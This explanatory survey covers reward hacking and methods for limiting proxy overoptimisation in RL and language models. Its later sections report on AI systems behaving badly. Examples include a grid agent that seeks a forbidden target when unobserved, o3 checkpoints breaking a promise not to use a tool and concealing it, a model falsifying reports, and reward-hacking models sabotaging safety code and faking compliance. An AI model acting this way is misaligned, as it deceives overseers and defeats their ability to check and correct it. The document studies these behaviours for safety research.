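They expected the problem to grow as models became more capable, but later results with language models are mixed. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between the proxy and true scores. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the smallest model overoptimised most readily. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests. Stronger agents had smaller gaps, although even the strongest had some gap. By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes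 an environment in which visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size.

These results are compatible if greater capability helps an agent both to exploit the proxy and to do the task properly. A strong coding agent can often pass the tests by solving the problem, so it needs shortcuts less. In the traffic simulation, stopping the cars scored higher than merging well, so greater skill made the bad policy easier to reach. Capable agents are therefore most concerning when the best exploit scores higher than doing the task properly.

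### Penalising unfamiliar situations

Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour could discourage the larger agents' solution. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, develop this idea. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r. They prove that

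true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies spend their time.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the trained policy might be worse than the base policy. With a better proxy, the trained policy can move further from the base policy and still be guaranteed to improve on it.

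The usual KL penalty compares the choices that two policies make in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy ends up in each situation and takes each action there. In the blood-sugar simulation, an agent that gave slightly less insulin each time made choices close to those of the base policy, but over time the patient's sugar levels moved far outside the healthy range.

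Chi-squared divergence also penalises new behaviour more heavily than KL divergence does. If the trained policy does something 1,000 times as often as the base policy, this contributes log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the average that gives KL divergence, but 999 to the one that gives chi-squared divergence. The policy that produced sensor errors above 1,000 once in 100 attempts had a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, but its chi-squared divergence would be about 100. With even heavier tails, chi-squared divergence could also become negligible.

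Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five settings, including three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues used. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. Scales differ between rows.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
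| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy with no penalty did great damage in every setting. The chi-squared penalty beat the usual KL penalty each time, though only slightly for the chatbot. The two ways of comparing policies are equivalent for the chatbot because each attempt is a single answer.

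The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers identified from the true reward. Designers who rarely see the true reward would find it harder to choose the strength, though the chi-squared penalty worked well across a wider range. Staying close to the base policy can also limit improvement. In the pandemic simulation, an agent trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65, so training with the penalty missed most of the possible improvement.

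### Choosing how to hold back

A KL limit or penalty is easy to add to most training methods and needs no careful evaluations while training runs. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strength of the limit or penalty matters a great deal. Under a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the proxy overrates one answer by 2 points. Before rescaling, this mistake makes the answer 7.4 times as likely if λ is 1, 55 times if λ is 0.5, and almost 3,000 times if λ is 0.25.

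In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n sampling came close to the highest reward possible for each KL budget, while common training methods fell well short. However, best-of-n sampling requires the model to write many answers to every question.

Designers can reduce a proxy's errors with an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. In the example with 1,000 attempts, averaging five proxies with independent errors would raise the winner's true value from 2.29 to 2.96. If all five shared half of their error variance, the true value would reach only 2.56, and adding more proxies would never raise it above 2.65.

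Averaging still lets one badly mistaken model raise the score. A pessimistic rule instead takes the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the models. If five reward models give an attempt 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, the average is 7.4 but the lowest score is 1. However, a pessimistic rule can also give good work a low score because one model scored it too low.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with five reward models and a quarter of the comparisons mislabelled. Under both pessimistic rules, best-of-n sampling showed no overoptimisation with up to 12,500 answers, but under plain averaging the true score eventually fell. In reinforcement learning, pessimism prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01). With a single reward model, preventing it required a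 weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

Neither averaging nor pessimism helps when all the models make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality.

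Separate pretraining runs also take a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less, in which three scoring components share one underlying model. It did about as well as three full reward models, although components that share so much might be more likely to make the same errors.

Early stopping can help even when every proxy shares a fault. The designers save versions of the policy during training, evaluate them carefully, and keep the best. They don't need to know what kind of error the proxy contains. But each evaluation takes a lot of work, and a sudden change like the one in the traffic simulation could happen between two evaluations.

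For the office robot, a small pessimistic ensemble with a light KL penalty would be a reasonable starting point, with careful evaluations to decide when to stop. Finding the exact stopping point matters less than avoiding a large overshoot, so designers who are unsure where the peak lies are better off stopping too early than going too far. In the best-of-n example, stopping at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence loses 25% of the possible gain, while going to four times the ideal loses all of it. With the formula for reinforcement learning, the losses are about 15% and 39%.

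## Using a small number of careful evaluations during training

Semi-supervised RL uses careful evaluations to train the robot, not just to show designers how good its policy is and when to stop training. The robot has to do well on every attempt but receives its true reward on only a few. Amodei and colleagues describe a random form, in which the attempts to evaluate are chosen by chance, and an active form, in which the robot selects the attempts whose evaluation would be most informative.

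The simplest method is to discard every attempt that nobody judged and run ordinary RL on the rest. If the robot needs 10,000 judged attempts and inspectors judge one in a hundred, it has to clean the office a million times. To learn faster, it also has to learn from the attempts that nobody judged.

### What an unjudged attempt can teach

The most direct proposal in the 2016 paper is to train a model to predict the result of the careful evaluation, then use its predictions as rewards for attempts that weren't evaluated, giving less weight to uncertain predictions. The robot could also find proxies that are easier to check this way. It might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a long inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. It would also have to learn where each proxy fails, for instance in rooms with rugs.

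In the active form, the robot could learn to spot and ask about notable events. Amodei and colleagues imagine a system learning an Atari game without seeing the score. It asks how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up, then asks about a bigger ship. A handful of answers may be enough to work out most of the scoring.

The robot can also learn how its actions affect the world from unjudged attempts, since bumping the table topples the vase whether or not anyone is scoring. Once an inspector has marked the robot down for breaking a vase, it can use these attempts to find out which movements tend to break one.

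Two further proposals change the kind of feedback. Distant supervision gives the system aggregate facts about its decisions, or rough rules that are often right. The staff might say that about five items in a hundred belong to somebody. A robot that shelves nothing can learn from this that it is making mistakes, but not which ones. In hierarchical RL, a top-level agent makes a few large decisions, such as "clear the meeting room", and rewards lower-level agents for carrying them out. Only the top-level agent needs the scarce true reward. But the rewards it gives are also proxies, and the paper notes that lower-level agents may fail it just as it may fail its human users.

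### Learning from less than 1% of the behaviour

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that reward prediction could work on difficult tasks. This method trained the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. Throughout training, people compared clips covering less than 1% of what the agent did, and the researchers kept refitting the reward model to these comparisons.

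With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary RL on a set of simulated robotics tasks. On Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons had mixed results. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no reward function, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

The timing of the feedback mattered. In tests where a program supplied the comparisons instead of people, an agent that got all its feedback at the start sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model was trained only on beginners' play and was a poor guide to what a good player should do next.

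These judgements were rare but not careful, since each clip lasted one or two seconds and people took three to five seconds to respond. The experiments therefore show that a reward model can greatly reduce the amount of human feedback needed when people can judge behaviour at a glance.

Recent work on reasoning in language models comes closer to the random form. *TraPO* (2025) trains a model on problems of which only 10% have known answers. The model earns reward for correct answers on those problems and for agreeing with itself on the rest, for example by giving its own most common answer. Self-agreement alone can reinforce a common mistake, so *TraPO* uses an unlabelled problem only if the model's success on it develops much as it does on the labelled ones. Its results come close to those from training with every answer known. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and the best method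 in a comparison in *DE-Venus* (2026) both beat full supervision with 10% of the labels.

An answer key gives much more feedback for the effort than an inspection, though, because trainers can use one known answer to grade every attempt at that problem throughout training. An inspector's report covers only one attempt by one version of the robot.

### Paying to see a reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to observe the reward. Each observation incurs a fixed penalty, c. The agent aims to maximise its total reward, including rewards it doesn't observe, minus the total penalty.

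Suppose the robot keeps finding old notebooks and estimates a 50% chance that people want them and a 50% chance that they are rubbish. Throwing out a wanted notebook would be a serious mistake, so the robot shelves them all. If they are rubbish, the clutter lowers the score by 1 point per visit. Asking once would show whether people want them and save an average of 0.5 points on each remaining visit. If a question takes up 20 points' worth of people's time, it is worth asking when more than 40 visits remain.

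The same evaluation is therefore worth less as the job nears its end. In the simplest version of the problem, where the agent chooses repeatedly among a few fixed options, Krueger and colleagues conclude that it should request evaluations for a while and then stop for good. An agent that requests an evaluation only if that single result would change its choice stops too soon, because one result rarely does.

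Over n rounds, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with √n when observing rewards adds nothing to the loss. It grows faster here because each observation adds the same fixed amount, however close the options are, whereas trying a slightly worse option would otherwise add only the difference in reward.

Some rewards are not worth evaluating because knowing them would not change what the agent should do. For example, if every route to the office passes through the same dirty lobby, a robot should choose the same route however bad the lobby is. In a test environment built around such unavoidable states, methods that estimated the value of each piece of information did better than simpler rules. In another environment, they requested evaluations too often and did worse. The experiments were small, and the agents had an accurate model of how their actions would change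 the environment.

### Rewards that nobody will ever see

Sometimes the agent has no way to see the reward, because the inspector has gone home or has no key to the room. Monitored Markov decision processes cover these cases. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an RL problem in terms of states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. The monitored version adds a monitor with its own states, which determines whether the agent sees the reward or a blank, but the reward counts toward the agent's total even when it is hidden.

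In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent in a corridor can press a button to switch on a monitor that lets it see rewards, but it is penalized for as long as the monitor stays on. The best policy is to walk to the far end with the monitor off and collect the reward there without seeing it. But the agent has to press the button at some point in training to find out that the reward is there.

If some rewards always stay hidden, a system cannot identify the best policy from any amount of experience. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) instead aims for the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value. A robot following this rule would not clean a room if nobody could ever check its work there and cleaning might do serious damage, even if cleaning would actually be safe and useful.

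Their algorithm adds a bonus of β/√N to each estimated reward, where N is the number of times the agent has seen that reward and β is a constant. The bonus encourages the agent to explore the rewards it has seen least often. If a reward never appears, however, N stays at zero and the agent would keep trying to observe it forever, so the algorithm assumes the worst about rewards the agent has not yet seen. That assumption could make the agent give up too early, so the algorithm devotes part of training solely to trying to observe those rewards.

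Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets close to the cautious optimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm also learned faster than an earlier one on more than 48 benchmarks. The theory assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing, so it doesn't cover an inspector who might mistake a clean-looking floor for a clean one.

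These methods keep a separate record for every situation, which is impossible in a real office. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used neural networks instead, in a simulation of a robot that waters plants. The robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room but learned to water plants properly in both halves. The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where the robot lost a point for watering one but never saw the penalty. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the other plants.

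This closely resembles the lost phone case. The robot had extended a sensible rule to objects that needed different treatment, and no feedback could correct it.

To make the robot more careful, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points and trained the policy to score well under the more pessimistic ones. In a test that included plants it had received no feedback on, the robot watered the most tempting unfamiliar type about a fifth as often as before, and still watered ordinary plants. Like other pessimistic ensembles, this method would not help if every model made the same mistake, such as taking a folded note for rubbish.

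### Would the robot stop hiding the dirt?

Amodei and colleagues suggest that rare but reliable evaluations could encourage a system to be open. A cleaning robot that seldom sees its true reward can use any easily obtained hint about it, such as the user's reaction on seeing the office. If the robot sweeps dirt under the rug, the user smiles anyway, and the smile no longer helps predict what an inspection would find. The robot should therefore avoid hiding dirt, since doing so would make its own information less reliable.

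The argument holds only if the robot benefits from better information later. The ideal agent in Krueger and colleagues' work does benefit, because it plans what to find out. Ordinary RL makes an action more likely when the attempt it was part of scored well, but does not reward the robot for keeping the user's smile informative on future attempts. A robot trained this way might still stop hiding dirt, but the reason would be that an inspector caught it or the designers corrected the reward model.

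How training scores attempts that nobody judged also matters. Mohammedalamen and Bowling let their watering robot request monitoring, which deducted 0.2 points per step. When a learned reward model filled in the missing rewards, the robot soon stopped requesting it. When missing rewards counted as zero, the robot requested monitoring all the time. It did so because watering a dry plant earned a point if monitored and nothing otherwise, so the requests were not a sign of openness. For an action with a true reward of −1, the same rule would favour avoiding monitoring.

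Finally, the inspector must be able to find the dirt, and the robot must not know when an inspection is coming, as with random checks under the rug. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an experiment that deliberately breaks the condition that inspections be unpredictable. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond, which it should reach, and a ghost, which it should avoid. Each square has a marker, visible to the agent, that shows whether the trainers will be able to tell what the agent reached there.

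The naive training method gave −1 for reaching the ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching either target otherwise. The agent learned to avoid the ghost when the trainers could see and to head for a nearby ghost when they couldn't. When the trainers discarded the attempts without oversight, the agent failed to learn however long it trained. A comparison method that used equally few attempts, but drew them from both overseen and unseen squares, eventually succeeded. Part of the problem was therefore that none of the labeled attempts showed the agent what to do without oversight.

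Gradient routing controls which part of the network learns from each attempt. The policy contains two small subnetworks. When the trainers see the agent reach the diamond, they update only one of them, and when they see it reach the ghost, they update only the other. Attempts without oversight update the whole network as usual. After training, they run the diamond subnetwork alone. This worked to some extent with oversight on 1% of attempts, and with 5% it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight.

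A later reproduction of the experiment found a much simpler remedy, which was to set aside some of the overseen attempts, test the agent on them regularly and keep the best version. This worked because the naive agent took time to learn to exploit the markers, so its true performance rose before it fell. With 1% oversight, this method did only slightly worse than gradient routing, and at other levels of oversight the two mostly performed about equally well.

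Early stopping is therefore the baseline that other methods need to outperform. However, it only selects the agent from before the bad behavior became dominant, and does not remove the incentive for that behavior. It also reserves some of the scarce labels for testing, and those labels have to resemble the cases that matter. Gradient routing requires a model that still behaves sensibly with part of its network switched off, and a larger model might not.

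### Train, stop, ask, update

The most complete recent test of these ideas on language models is by Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They had in mind work that experts can judge well but only in small amounts. Their basic loop is as follows:

1. Train the policy against a proxy, which is a language model acting as grader.
2. Check a sample of its work with the expert from time to time, and stop when the expert's scores fall.
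3. Collect written feedback from the expert on the policy's latest work.
4. Use the feedback to update the proxy, then continue training.

They tried it on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the best first experiment for a proposed alignment research project. Stronger models stood in for the human experts, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The model being trained also served as the starting point for its own grader.

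To measure how much improvement was possible, they trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 evaluations. This raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then measured what share of that improvement each method using fewer expert evaluations achieved.

| Task | Proxy never updated | Proxy updated through its prompt | Proxy updated by fine-tuning |
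|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 8% | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer evaluations | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | 39% | About 35%, with 30 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The figures in the second column already include the benefit of stopping training at the right time. Even so, a fixed proxy was nearly useless with the weaker model.

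To update the grader through its prompt, Ye and Benton gave it a new rubric. The expert model wrote each rubric after reading ten pieces of work with both graders' comments. They generated up to 20 rubrics at a time and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. The story run used about 3,000 evaluations over four rounds, nearly all of them to choose between rubrics and check for overoptimisation. Almost all the improvement came in the first round. For the research plans, the rubrics did no better than the original prompt, perhaps because they added little to what the stronger model had already learned.

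Fine-tuning trains the grader itself to reproduce the expert's written assessments. For stories, the version with the fewest evaluations began with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update, while the version with the most began with 20,000 and added 10,000. These graders stayed reliable enough that updates could follow a fixed schedule, without waiting for the expert's scores to fall. Fine-tuning on very few examples made the story grader agree less with the expert, and agreement improved only after more examples.

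The written comments seem to matter a great deal. A grader trained on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the most expensive version, led to overoptimisation within 200 steps of every update. One trained on the comments without the scores recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as one trained on both. A grader can't learn from a score of 62 whether the plot or the prose was at fault. But the comments may not explain the whole difference, because the score-only grader also produced its number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first.

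Fresh feedback also helped. When Ye and Benton retrained the story policy from scratch, it reached the best known performance with the second- and third-round graders, but not with the first-round grader, which was based only on the untrained policy's stories.

### Measuring whether the graders agree

Throughout, Ye and Benton tracked how well the proxy agreed with the expert. For each prompt, they took several answers and calculated each answer's advantage, roughly its score minus the average score for that prompt. They calculated the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the expert's for each prompt, then averaged it over the prompts.

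Suppose the expert gives three stories on the same topic 60, 50 and 40, and the proxy gives them 70, 60 and 80. The expert's advantages are 10, 0 and −10, and the proxy's are 0, −10 and 10, so their correlation is −0.5. Training makes each story more or less likely according to the proxy's advantage, so the next step would favour the story the expert liked least. Comparing stories within a topic also prevents the expert and proxy's shared preference for certain topics from being mistaken for agreement about quality.

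The statistic comes from a simple approximation. If a small training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage, the expected change in the expert's score is proportional to the average of

expert's score × proxy's advantage.

A positive correlation should therefore mean that the policy is about to improve, but these predictions were often too optimistic, with gains predicted even as the expert's scores fell. This is possibly because some failures, such as incoherent or extremely long stories, appear suddenly. Agreement also declined as training went on. It was still useful for choosing between graders built in the same way, but measuring it cleanly took about 1,000 evaluations, so a designer with only a few hundred should use them to evaluate the policy's results instead.

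All these results use a model in place of the expert. The same model supplied the feedback and the final scores, so "100% of the gap" means that the policy scored as well with that model as a directly trained policy did. When direct training ran longer, the outputs became very similar to one another and the researchers had to stop it manually, which suggests that the model was also an imperfect proxy. The experiments covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method.

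### Is it worth choosing what to judge?

The 2016 paper called the active form the most interesting. Its appeal is that picking scarce evaluations at random seems wasteful, but later evidence has been less encouraging.

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In tests with simulated feedback, this did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Ye and Benton tried choosing the work on which the proxy's grades varied most, and also tried choosing the work on which the proxy and the expert differed most. Neither method produced a better-aligned grader than random choice. Two rubrics written from the same examples differed more than the selection methods did on average, so the choice of examples mattered little.

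*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection of the fresh comparisons used to train language models repeatedly. Active selection brought negligible gains over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that a modern model's own answers are varied enough for a random sample to be informative. Active selection helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When this model was trained for harmlessness, random selection sometimes badly damaged its general abilities, lowering its scores on standard benchmarks by about 10 percentage points on average, while active selection preserved those abilities.

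The main evidence on the other side is Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which matched the results of 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers, and 100 small reward predictors estimated which of each pair a person would prefer. The system selected for comparison the pair on which their predictions differed most. In a task to classify the sentiment of a comment, it selected "positive" and "Neutral." rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because a choice between two answers with the same meaning reveals almost nothing.

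Updating the models continuously, instead of collecting all the comparisons first, produced part of the tenfold saving and doesn't require active selection. Active selection added a further large gain. A reward model both simulated the human choices and judged the final results, so the experiment shows how quickly a system can learn one grader's preferences but doesn't show whether real users would be happier. The team projected a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons by extrapolation.

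The conflict may be partly about what "active" means. Oh and colleagues tested only one method, which picked prompts where the model was uncertain and then pairs of answers that it already rated very differently. The DeepMind method looked for pairs on which its predictors gave conflicting predictions, which seems a better way to find an informative question. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports consistent gains over earlier methods from a new rule for choosing uncertain pairs. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning by choosing which problems should get a true answer.

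For most designers, fresh feedback and written reasons seem safer to rely on than clever ways of selecting which cases to evaluate. Selection becomes more worthwhile when each evaluation takes hours of an expert's time, because the extra computing is then small by comparison. But these methods all select cases the system is uncertain about, so they can miss confident mistakes, such as when a robot is sure that a folded note is rubbish.

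### A budget for one training run

"A small number" of evaluations can still be a lot of work. At three hours each, the 3,000 evaluations in the rubric experiment would take 9,000 hours, or about four and a half years of one person's time. Suppose the office robot's designers have cut an inspection to twenty minutes, including a short written report. They could then divide 1,000 or 3,000 hours of inspections like this:

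| Use | Proxy with a rubric | Fine-tuned proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the first proxy | 10 | 3,000 |
| Updating it on fresh attempts | 10 (one update) | 4,500 (three updates) |
| Choosing between candidate proxies | 1,600 | 0 |
| Eight checks on the policy during training | 800 | 800 |
| Final test | 400 | 400 |
| Following up suspicious attempts | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 3,000 | 9,000 |

The figures for teaching, updating and choosing proxies, and the size of each check, are based on Ye and Benton's story experiments. The rest are rough judgements. An office robot may need quite different numbers.

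Each check uses 100 inspections. If scores vary between offices with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A fall of less than about 3 points could therefore be due to chance. Inspecting the same 100 offices each time would reduce the noise, as long as the robot doesn't train in them.

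The proxy can also make the checks more precise. The designers score thousands of attempts with it, use the inspections to learn how its scores relate to the true ones, and correct the average proxy score accordingly. If the correlation between the two scores is r, n inspections combined with the proxy give an estimate nearly as precise as n/(1 − r²) inspections alone. With r at 0.7, 100 inspections are equivalent to about 196. If r falls to 0.3 as the policy learns to exploit the proxy, they are equivalent to only about 110, so the designers should re-estimate r at every check.

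The final test needs inspections separate from those used to choose among the eight saved versions of the policy. If all eight were equally good, the highest-scoring one would still score about 1.4 points too high on average, because the designers picked it for its score.

The designers should choose most of the attempts to inspect at random, including some from times and rooms where the robot might not predict an inspection. They should reserve the rest of the inspections for suspicious attempts, to catch rare, serious mistakes that random samples of this size would probably miss.

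Three hundred inspections are probably too few to update the proxy. The designers could still divide them into four checks of 50 and a final test of 100, which would let them stop training against a fixed proxy near the point where it gives the best results. How much this helps depends heavily on the grader they start with, as the gap between 8% and 39% in the two experiments suggests.

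## Finding out whether the trained system pursues the task or its score

We can learn from a robot's score how well it did, but little about why. Suppose two trained robots both put phones on the lost-property shelf. One does it because the staff want their phones back, and the other because it has learned that its grader gives points for shelved phones. As long as the grader rewards the right things, both shelve every phone and earn the same score.

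More tests of the same kind don't help. Suppose the designers think the two explanations are equally likely, and either robot would pass any given inspection with a probability of 99%. After 1,000 passes the explanations are still equally likely, because each pass was equally probable under both. The designers can tell the robots apart only in cases where the grader rewards something other than what the staff want, and good designers try to remove such cases from training.

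The second robot is reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses its behaviour based on what it believes its grader rewards. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which tries to measure this tendency in language models.

A reward-seeking robot may never reward hack, because it cleans properly as long as its grader judges well. A robot can also reward hack without seeking reward. It may sweep dirt under the rug only because doing so scored well in past attempts, without any internal representation of a grader.

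The motive matters when the grader is absent or mistaken. A robot that cared only about its grade would have no reason to shelve the phone if nobody were grading. Training can't easily remove this motive, because a robot that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward. Approval also may not be the robot's final aim. OpenAI notes in its own account of the study that a system might seek approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification.

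### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to test whether a system pursues the task or its score is to change what it believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. The obvious way to do this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models can recognise this as a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that. In another, it treated the stated preference as a trap.

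The researchers therefore installed each belief by further training the model under study to predict the text of about 4,600 documents set in a world where the belief was true. A language model wrote these documents, which included memos, news articles and academic papers. They described only what graders or other people preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the model under study couldn't copy a described behaviour.

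An early version of the method, which changed one belief at a time, failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might adopt a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

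To rule this out, the final version gives each copy of the model two opposed beliefs. In one copy, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions, the measure is

R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

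The result is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and zero for one that ignores both. Højmark and colleagues usually convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. A rate of 98% can rise by only two percentage points, so subtracting the raw rates could hide a strong effect that log-odds would show.

They first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. It was less successful with the user-pleasing version, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, so the extra training may have been too weak to overcome that.

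### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed only at capabilities. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict. They then measured the style of each copy's code on 14 sets of tasks.

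When one of the two authorities was the grader, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between users, the leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, which should have widened those gaps too. The grader's gap clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

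Coding style is not a moral issue, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needed the tool to complete its coding task. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other believed the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
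|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It also reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail unless the model used the tool. It then promised never to use the tool, used it, and didn't tell the user. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small early in training and large late.

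The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing (87%), so that belief did not make it less honest. It became mostly honest when it believed honesty earned reward, even though in the same documents the leadership preferred task completion. That is encouraging if one only wants honest behaviour while a grader is checking for it, but the honesty could disappear once the grader is gone.

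The method also gave plausible results on models that other people had trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem. The average gap in favour of whichever the grader preferred, comprehensions or loops, was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap was 2 points in the original and 15 in the reward-hacking version. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

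These results do not show how often a released product seeks reward. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training and came from one run of one model family. Most of the tasks were short. The installed beliefs were false and artificial, and training a model on 20 million tokens of invented documents could change more than its beliefs. Some copies also failed to recall the documents while working, though they could answer direct questions about them.

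A negative result would be especially hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so if a designer found no gap in a new model, the reason might be that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't change its beliefs. A more capable model might even detect that someone had altered its beliefs. For now, the method is better for comparing checkpoints from one training run than for showing that a single model doesn't seek reward.

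### When cheating spreads

The Redwood models raise the question of whether a system that learns to cheat in one setting will misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed that it can. They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's real training. Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts, misconduct rose on all six of their evaluations. It did not rise in a comparison run in which the researchers used the same environments but discouraged cheating.

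The model's new misconduct went well beyond faking test results. According to The Decoder, it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors, and pretended to follow safety rules while hiding its real objectives. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

Similarly, rewarding the office robot for hiding dirt might also make it more willing to lie about a broken vase. One possible explanation is that the model had learned from its original training data that cheating is wrong, so rewarding it for cheating strengthened a general tendency to do things it represents as wrong.

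If that is right, the instructions given during training should matter, and they did. When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, it still learned to cheat, but blatant misconduct elsewhere almost disappeared. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* adds that Anthropic already uses this method in training its Claude models. Strict instructions against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely in a model that cheated anyway.

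Stopping the model from cheating, by fixing the environments or penalising the cheats, also worked, as did safety training on varied situations. Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, was less successful because the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Designers who tested it only in chat would have thought they had solved the problem.

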